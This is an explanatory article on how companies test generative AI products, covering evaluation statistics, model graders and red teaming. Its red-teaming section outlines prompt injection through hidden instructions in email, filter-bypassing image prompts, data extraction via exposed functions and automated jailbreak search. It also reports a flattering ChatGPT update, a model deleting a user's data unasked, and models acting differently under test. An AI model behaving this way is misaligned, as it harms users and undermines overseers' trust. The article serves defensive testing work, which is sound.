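# Internal testing and quality assurance for deployed generative AI products

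## What is tested in a generative AI product, and why failures slip through

Companies test generative AI products internally to find faults in a chatbot, coding agent or image generator before the public does. The product includes everything the user encounters. Its central part is a model, a large file of learned numbers that turns an input into text, code or pictures. The other parts can also fail, and much of the difficulty of testing comes from how the parts interact.

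Testing for generative AI products takes its practices and vocabulary from ordinary software. In a 1988 history of software testing, Dave Gelperin and William Hetzel found little difference between testing and debugging before 1957. After that, testers tried to show that a program met its requirements, and from about 1979 they tried to break it. Dogfooding is the practice of having employees use their own company's product in their work. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006) gives two stories about where the term came from. In one, the actor Lorne Greene, who advertised Alpo dog food, fed it to his own dogs. In the other, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the company's product at each annual shareholders' meeting.

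### The parts of a product

A company builds several layers around the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions the product sends to the model with every conversation. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search. Memory keeps notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and filters block some inputs and outputs. The interface has default settings that most users never change. Serving software runs the model on the company's machines and assembles the exact text the model receives. A change to any of these layers can alter the product's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

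In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, sometimes without provocation. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update had accidentally put old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. It traced the posts to a few instructions: to be blunt without fear of offending the "politically correct", to sound human and engaging, and to match the tone of the post being answered. In threads that already contained extremist posts, matching the tone led Grok to produce more extremist content.

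xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. That diagnosis is the company's own, and any company would rather blame a paragraph of text than its model. Another model might have taken the same lines harmlessly, so the fault probably belongs to the combination. Either way, a test of the model without those lines would have missed it.

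Serving software does its damage less visibly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, publishes its Kimi K2 model for others to run, and offers a benchmark of 4,000 requests that checks whether the model calls tools correctly. On Moonshot's own service the model made 1,286 valid calls. An engineer who ran the same benchmark on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, got 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the search for the cause:

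- vLLM dropped a formatting parameter, so each prompt stopped right after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then carried on the text instead of answering it.
- Where an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a data structure, and the raw notation of that structure ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM's parser threw out valid tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

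After the prompt formatting was fixed, the count rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these with an extra component that restricts what the model can output. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across the firms that serve it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also published two postmortems on faults in the layers around a model.

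Testing the whole product catches such faults but makes them harder to locate. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on other companies' models. Many could not act on their evaluation results because they could not tell whether the prompt, the model or the retrieval step (which fetches documents for the model to draw on) had caused a bad answer. The vLLM engineer isolated the cause by building the prompt by hand and sending it directly to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, which indicated that the formatting had caused them.

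### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

An ordinary software test gives a program an input and fails if the output differs from the expected one. This works if a given input always produces one predictable output, which *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) identifies as an assumption of the standard methods. Generative products violate this assumption in several ways.

Most prompts, such as "summarise this meeting", have no single right answer. The test oracle, which is testers' term for whatever decides that a test has passed, therefore cannot be one correct text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that an answer acceptable to a product manager may not be acceptable to a technical lead. Even the builders may misjudge an answer. A researcher on a car's voice interface told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which the engineers saw a bug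 but the user was delighted with the result. Companies therefore replace the exact comparison with a grader, which is a person, program or model that scores the output against a written criterion, though the grader can also be wrong.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends metamorphic testing, a technique from 1998 that does not require knowing the right answer. The tester instead checks a relation between two outputs. For example, paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. Testers can use one relation for millions of automatically generated tests. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests, built on 36 relations, against three older language models, and on average 18% failed. But when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. In the others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. Someone still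 has to decide whether two texts say the same thing, which is the kind of judgement the method was meant to avoid.

The same prompt can also give different outputs, which engineers call non-determinism. Part of it is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z_i for every candidate token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

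p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. T is a setting called temperature. A high temperature spreads the choice over many tokens, and as T approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token.

Commercial services can return different outputs for identical requests even with T set to zero, which should make the output repeatable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that the scores also fluctuate between identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the main reason. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add the numbers. When two tokens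 have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts diverge from that point.

Thinking Machines sent one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With computing routines that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed trial, however, such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

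How much a model's output varies between runs of the same prompt depends on the model and its settings. At temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. Many of these differences are harmless changes of wording, but some affect whether an answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, early rounding differences can grow until they change the accuracy of the final answers. One passing run therefore doesn't show that a prompt passes reliably. If a prompt produces a bad answer in eight of 1,000 runs, a single run will miss the fault 99.2%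 of the time. A regression, where something works less well in the new version than in the previous one, may then show up only as a higher failure rate over many runs.

Testers also cannot list every possible input. They can check a date field by trying the ends of its range and a few values in the middle, but a chat box accepts any text, and its response depends on more than the latest message. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) lists the dialogue history, the state of the system and outside knowledge among the things that shape the reply. The result for one prompt is also a poor guide to the result for a similar one. In the drift experiments, small changes to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's share of distinct outputs at temperature zero from 24% to 57%.

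### The arithmetic of rare failures

Since testers can only sample the possible conversations, the chance of meeting a failure depends on how often it happens and how many conversations they try. Suppose a failure has frequency f. One test avoids it with probability 1 − f, and n independent tests all avoid it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

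A failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. The company would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the same failure appears about 1,000 times a day. That volume is realistic. OpenAI's Adam Fry told the newsletter Big Technology in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

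A test run with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures daily.

The formula also overstates the chance of catching a failure, because it gives the chance that the failure occurs during testing, not that somebody recognises it. If the grader notices only half of the cases, f is in effect halved. The formula further assumes that test prompts resemble what users will type, and that every prompt carries the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) drops the last assumption and gives each query its own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). Much of the risk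 then comes from the few queries with the highest p_i.

A query that looks safe in one run may still have a small chance of producing harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues use these small chances to forecast failures that a test set may be too small to reveal. They estimate the chance for every test query, take the ten highest values, fit a line to how they rise as the sample grows, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. In misuse tests that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method helps testers decide where to look harder, but it requires test queries drawn from the same population as the real ones, which a company can only guess at for a product nobody has used yet.

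### From offline evaluation to monitoring

Companies respond by testing in stages, each with a different kind of sample. The details differ between firms, but a candidate (a new version that the company is considering for release) usually passes through something like this:

1. Offline evaluations run a fixed set of prompts or tasks on the candidate, which gives scores to set beside the previous version's.
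2. Hands-on testing adds experienced people who may notice a fault for which nobody wrote a test, such as a grating tone.
3. Red teaming adds deliberate attempts to make the system fail, by people or programs playing attackers or ordinary users.
4. Staff use, or dogfooding, adds the long and untidy tasks of employees' own work.
5. A small user trial adds members of the public, either in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users of the new version with users of the old one, or in a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first.
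6. Full release adds scale, and with it the failures too rare for any earlier stage.
7. Monitoring adds the complaints and measurements that tell the company whether it needs a rollback, a return of users to the previous version.

The number of conversations and the harm from each undiscovered fault both rise steeply along this list. Running 10,000 offline tests would probably not trigger the one-in-100,000 failure. A trial on 1% of the imagined product's traffic would trigger it about ten times a day, but each time it would affect a customer.

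Many teams do much less than the full sequence. Of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts, 13 tried automated tests and 12 began with "vibe checks", or informal trials of the system. Most had no dedicated evaluation group. But the same paper cites a study of Microsoft, a well-resourced company, in which teams put 76.6% of their testing effort into manual work and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

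### Quality failures and safety failures

Companies have long sorted the failures found at these stages into two categories. A quality failure makes the product worse for the user, such as a wrong answer, a broken tool call or a superficial summary. A safety failure harms the user or someone else, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. The category affected how a failure was handled. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company's blocking tests, which can stop a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception were used more to track progress.

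That division fails once people rely on a product's answers, because faults in tone or accuracy are then more than annoying. An engineer on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report. Style instructions to be engaging led Grok to produce hate speech. After an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said it would block launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, partly because so many people had begun to use the product for deeply personal advice.

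Another reason to test quality and safety together is that the same edit to a system prompt or filter can affect both. A filter tightened against dangerous requests, for example, may start refusing harmless ones. Separate teams, each looking at its own scores, could approve a change that worsens the other team's results. Quality and safety still require different evidence. An average over many ordinary prompts is useful for judging quality, but a good average can hide a single response that causes the gravest kind of harm.

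## Test suites, automatic graders and release thresholds

A test suite consists of the prompts or tasks used in an offline evaluation and the rules for scoring the outputs. A run usually produces a single percentage. Its usefulness depends on decisions the team made before the run, mostly about what to test and how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Building a suite

A team first lists the behaviours it wants to test. Some come from the company's written specification of how the product should behave, and others from faults that users or testers have found. Teams can fail to test for behaviour that their own specification covers. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But when OpenAI released a sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025, it had no deployment evaluation that tracked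 this behaviour.

One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues uses a matrix to guard against such gaps. The team lists what must not happen, identifies the hazards that could lead to it, and turns those into requirements. Each test is linked to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement broke. The matrix also makes it easy to spot requirements that have no test.

A real fault illustrates the later steps. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. It was unclear whether the user wanted to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask. It wrote code that removed the rows without making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A written rule covers this fault, since the Model Spec instructs the model to state its assumptions and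 ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

The next step is to collect prompts. That conversation alone would make a poor test, because the behaviour at issue is checking before destroying something. The suite also needs ambiguous requests about files, mail folders and database tables. It needs clear requests too, because otherwise a model that asks a question every time would get full marks. Sheahan reports a real example of this fault, a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same "shall I go on?" type of question.

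Test prompts can come from staff, red teaming, or real conversations whose users consent. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute, and one of van der Maden's interviewees called them "bordering on useless" for the product at hand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Kaur accepts that attack prompts should differ from everyday ones, but a company can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter a fault.

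Then someone writes the criteria. Van der Maden's interviewees described replacing vague words with things a grader can check, so that "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". For the macro, one criterion might be that the answer passes if it asks which cells the user means, or if its code cannot delete anything else. Ordinary code can grade length, format and forbidden phrases, but a person or a model has to grade a criterion like the macro one.

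Finally, the team sets a threshold and decides what happens when a candidate misses it. The threshold may be an absolute limit, such as no more than 1% destructive answers, or a comparison with the previous version. Either way, setting it requires a value judgement about how much failure is acceptable. A blocking test stops the release, so it needs a reliable grader and enough tasks that a candidate rarely fails by chance. A test whose result is only recorded can be rougher, provided somebody reads the result. Kaur recommends fixing the decision criteria before the run, which makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score.

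### Graders made from models

A model grader is cheap enough to run on every answer in a large test suite. Only three of van der Maden's 19 interviewees were using one, and another had rejected the idea as an untraceable "black box".

Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake: it fails some good answers and passes some bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what this does to a pass rate. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The pass rate that comes out is, on average,

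p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Their example is a grader with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, which gives p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A product that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Differences also shrink, so a fall in true accuracy from 70% to 67% appears as a fall from 72% to 70.2%.

Turning the equation round recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

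The team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers, and those estimates are uncertain. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the corrected figure for a product near 70% could be off by about 8 points either way, however many answers the grader scores. It may be better to have people grade the product directly. Lee and colleagues tried seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None was accurate enough to do better than using the same number of human labels to grade the answers directly. On an easier benchmark, a small model was accurate enough. Graders should become useful for more tasks as models improve. Sheahan found that GPT-5's severity ratings matched those of human experts more closely than the ratings of two older OpenAI models did.

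The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both versions of a product, but known biases can make this assumption false. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that model graders tend to favour long or confident answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. A change that shortens answers can therefore look worse than it is.

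Arawjo built an artificial data set to show this. An interview-practice product gets a new prompt that makes its feedback plainer and shorter, worth a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25, and the grader rewards length. Over 60 practice sessions the grader's scores showed a tie. A person then labelled 15 random outputs from each version, and the corrected result put the plain version 1.43 points ahead. The correction, called prediction-powered inference, has a simple core:

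corrected average = grader's average on all outputs + average of (human score − grader's score) on the labelled outputs

The grader in this example looked fine by the usual check, since its agreement with the human labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected graders produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference where no real one exists. Arawjo recommends applying the correction however high the agreement is, with at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per version, on the same tasks for both. Anyone improving the grader's prompt should use other examples, because fitting the grader to the labelled ones makes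 the correction underestimate its errors.

A release limit needs a similar adjustment. Suppose a team tolerates a failure rate of α, and its grader flags a share t of bad answers and a share f of good ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert this into a limit on flagged answers:

α′ = f + (t − f)α

For the grader above, t is 0.7 and f is 0.1, so a 5% limit on real failures becomes a 13% limit on flagged answers. Feng and colleagues then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in t and f. With the same 200 labels, the margin is nearly 5 percentage points, which lowers the limit to about 8%. Even a faultless product would normally fail, because this grader flags 10% of good answers. Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so the team would do best to label more good answers or find a grader that raises fewer false alarms.

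### Criteria drift

These corrections all rely on the human labels being correct, but people change their standards while they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners write tests for a program that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. A tool suggested criteria, the practitioners marked outputs good or bad, and the tool looked for graders that matched their marks.

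Participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, though the tool made them start a new round to do so. They also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. One participant marked outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing they were bad. Participants also interpreted "no hashtags" differently, although it sounded exact. One meant that the program should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the # sign. The tool gave both the same code, which only checked for the # character.

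The study had only nine participants, each working for up to 40 minutes, so it cannot show how common criteria drift is in companies. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would eliminate it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs. Some of this drift is simply learning. One participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it." Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" after watching the program fail is more worrying, because in a blocking test it would lower the standard to whatever the product already does.

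Drift also makes scores from different periods hard to compare. If the criterion changed in March, a score from February measures something else. Shankar and colleagues point to teachers, who adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. A product team can likewise regrade earlier outputs. It should also rescore the previous version of the product under the new criterion and check the model grader against the new labels.

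### What a clean run proves

Suppose the grader is sound and the candidate passes every one of n tests. The 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of such a clean run, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a product passes every test in a suite, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the product may still fail once in 1,000 uses. After 520, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, so none of them could rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

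More common faults can be ruled out with a manageable number of prompts. If 299 prompts produce no failures, a company can exclude a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Kaur also shows that more prompts are needed when a bad release would do more harm. A company that thinks its product is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, and considers a bad release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, would need 915 prompts without a failure before releasing. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204.

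The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and suites seldom satisfy that, because people write prompts in families of paraphrases. The usual adjustment divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. With families of ten and ρ = 0.1, 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 530. Mistakes by the grader weaken the result too. If it misses 30% of bad answers, 3,000 clean and independent tests support a bound of only one in 700.

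Running each prompt only once can also miss safety failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures in about 5.5% of runs when the same prompts were repeated at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and using three runs raised agreement to 95%. These percentages will differ for other models and prompts.

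The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the suite. A thousand answers about spreadsheets without a failure are little evidence of how the model will handle mail folders. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Finding a small regression

Most test runs include some failures, so the team has to judge whether a candidate is worse than the version it would replace. Even a small drop can matter. One change to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%. If the true pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, a team might want an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

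If each version runs its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, n is about 3,750 tasks per version.

Much of that effort goes into cancelling out luck, because one version may simply draw harder tasks. If both versions run the same tasks, this source of noise disappears and only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Let d be the share of such tasks and δ the fall in the pass rate:

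n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.09 and δ = 0.03, n is about 780. In a typical run, about 47 tasks would go from pass to fail and 23 from fail to pass. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version of McNemar's 1947 test to judge such results. If the two versions are equally good, each changed task is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass, like a fair coin toss. A fair coin gives 47 or more heads in 70 tosses only about 0.3% of the time, so the team can be fairly sure the new version is worse.

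The saving depends on how often the two versions disagree:

| Design | Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect a fall from 70% to 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | does not apply | about 3,750 per version |
| Same tasks | 20% | about 1,740 |
| Same tasks | 9% | about 780 |
| Same tasks | 5% | about 430 |

Some disagreement between scores is only noise. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Using different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. Random sampling of answers adds more noise, which a testing team can reduce by running each task several times and averaging the scores. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that with pass-or-fail scores and tasks of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per task cut the variance of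 the average by a third and four cut it by half. Under these assumptions, no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks also adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

A fixed rule such as "ignore anything under two points" is a poor substitute for these calculations. In one of Kübler's experiments, storing part of the model's working data at lower precision lowered the score by 0.79 points across about 25,000 tasks. The two-point rule would have ignored this drop, but the test gave overwhelming evidence that it was real. But changing only the hardware moved the score on one of the smaller benchmarks by 0.53 points.

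Published evaluations often understate their uncertainty. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the width of the error bars on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

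Companies also run many suites on each candidate. With 40 suites and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, two will raise an alarm on average when nothing is wrong. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling all the tasks to look for a general decline. To catch damage to a single skill, they compare the largest drop in any suite with the largest drop that chance would produce among all the suites.

The grader in Lee's example shrinks the three-point fall to 1.8 points, so the team would need about 10,000 tasks per version if it used separate samples.

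### How suites wear out

A test suite becomes less informative as products improve and as developers become familiar with it. Saturation is the simplest case. If the current version passes 99% of 500 tasks, it fails only five, so a candidate that halves the failure rate will pass only two or three more.

Tasks that every version passes, or every version fails, make a comparison more expensive but add little information. Kübler and colleagues ran the same small model ten times on 12,032 benchmark questions, with a little randomness, and 5,604 of them had the same result every time. They propose leaving such questions out when looking for regressions. In a check on two compressed versions of the model, however, these questions accounted for 11% and 14% of the changed results. It makes sense to drop them from everyday comparisons but still run the full set occasionally, because many users will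 notice a fault that breaks easy tasks.

Leakage, which is harder to see, occurs when test prompts or close copies of them get into a model's training data. The score then rises without a matching improvement on other requests. Public benchmarks are the most exposed, but a company's private tests can leak too. The conversations Sheahan analysed came from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A company that draws both tests and training examples from such conversations has to make sure that none is used for both.

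Developers can tune a product to its test suite even if no test tasks have leaked, by repeatedly reading the failures and editing the system prompt until those tasks pass. If they try 20 edits that make no real difference, on a suite of 500 tasks where the pass/fail results of any two versions differ on 9% of tasks, the best of the 20 will on average score nearly two percentage points above the original by luck. Small suites make this worse. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets and found that choosing the top scorer on 20 tickets picked an inferior prompt 43% of the time.

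Fresh test prompts can reveal that the old ones leaked or that the model was tuned to them. Kaur recommends reporting how much better a model resists familiar families of attack than families held back from its developers, and the same comparison works for quality. A model tuned on the Excel case might learn to ask before deleting spreadsheet rows but still empty a mail folder without asking. The new prompts should cover the same behaviours at the same difficulty, and nobody working on the product should have seen them. Because the old and new prompts are separate samples, detecting a small gap takes many prompts, but about 350 in each set will usually reveal a drop from 70% to 60%. Once developers start fixing the failures they find in the new set, it is no longer a fresh test, and the team has to write another.

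## Red teaming before release

Red teams try to make a product fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the test suite. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term by the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the term, and AI companies followed.

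Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe its work up to October 2024, by which time it had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix: 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for assistants. In three cases out of four, then, the team was attacking something built around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons:

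1. Find out what the system can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks.
2. Simple tricks often work as well as attacks that require calculations on the model's internal numbers.
3. Red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that people have already defined.
4. Automation helps a team cover more ground.
5. Human judgement remains crucial, especially in specialist fields, unfamiliar cultures and emotional situations.
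6. Harmful content such as stereotypes or hate speech is common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing these systems, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

### An operation from start to finish

Microsoft's red team describes each case by the system under test, the actor the team is imitating, the weakness that lets the attack work and the impact on the victim. In one of its examples, the system is an assistant that summarises email, and the actor is a scammer who sends the user a message containing hidden instructions. The weakness is that language models are bad at distinguishing their instructions from the text they are processing. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injections. The impact might be stolen data, if the assistant passes on a malicious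 link and the user clicks it.

The team starts its planning from the impact, which comes last in that description, and works backwards. A team that starts from a list of clever attacks may find many problems that would never matter in use. Which impacts matter depends on the product. The same model carries far more risk when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write fiction. It also depends on what the model can do. Testers needn't try requests in an obscure encoding on a small model that can't read it, but a larger model may decode and follow such requests.

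Next, the team decides what kind of user to imitate. Most safety research assumes an attacker, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user who did nothing to provoke it. Microsoft's red teamers have therefore held long conversations with chatbots while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they wrote prompts describing office scenes without specifying anyone's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

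Red teams probe the whole product. One service that used AI to process video relied on an outdated piece of ordinary video software, through which an attacker could reach the company's internal systems. In another operation, testers got a product to reveal some of its internal functions and then to write code that called them. By running that code, they extracted private user data. A team that tested only the models would have missed the first fault and seen only part of the second.

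A finding is of little use to a developer who can't reproduce it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) lists what testers commonly record: the prompt and output or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Testers should also record the product's version and settings. Because the same prompt can give different outputs, they should note how many times they tried it and how often the failure appeared.

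Somebody then has to decide whether the finding is a fault. Red teamers testing the voice mode of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. That could help a fraudster, and it was also an error because the product should use only its preset voices. OpenAI built a safeguard and an automated test for departures from the preset voice. When no written policy covers a finding, the company has to write one or change its description of how the model should behave.

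Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. In the video case, the service's developers updated the old software and moved it to an environment without network access. This division frees a small group of specialists to move on to the next product and spares them from judging their own repairs. However, the product team can put new features ahead of a fix unless someone outside the team can delay the release.

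Finally, the red team attacks the repaired product. It needs to try variations of the original prompt, because a fix may block one wording and leave similar ones working. It also needs to try harmless requests, because the fix may have made the product refuse them. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, covering many kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attacking and defending continually may work better than a single round, partly because repairs can introduce new risks.

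### Employees, outside experts and programs

Employees can start red teaming early, while the product is still changing and the company doesn't want outsiders to see it. Ahmad and colleagues use internal red teams to decide where outside testers should concentrate. But employees have an interest in the launch. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to enforce it.

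Outside experts bring independence and knowledge the company lacks. OpenAI has used them since 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL-E 2. Those testers found a class of innocent-sounding descriptions that got sexual images past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Scientists later judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. Other outside testers work through specialist firms or enter public contests.

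Ahmad and colleagues also discuss which version of the product outsiders should test. Testing an early model without safeguards shows its capabilities, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A later version with filters is closer to what users will get, though it may still lack the live product's monitoring and enforcement. Only the released product is fully representative, but testing it means waiting until the public already has access. Outside testing is also slow and expensive, and reading disturbing material can harm the testers. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

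The system cards that companies publish with new models now report a mix of red-teaming methods. Anthropic describes internal and external red teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined expert and outside testers with an automated search for universal jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). The search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds an evaluation by an outside firm, Gray Swan, based on 1,810 selected prompt injections. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

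Automated red teaming uses a program, now often a language model, to write attacks, read the replies and try again. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose. Training rewarded it for each genuine failure it caused, and rewarded the defending models for resisting the attack and finishing their task. OpenAI then tested it on a copy of a prompt-injection contest that human red teamers had attempted, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

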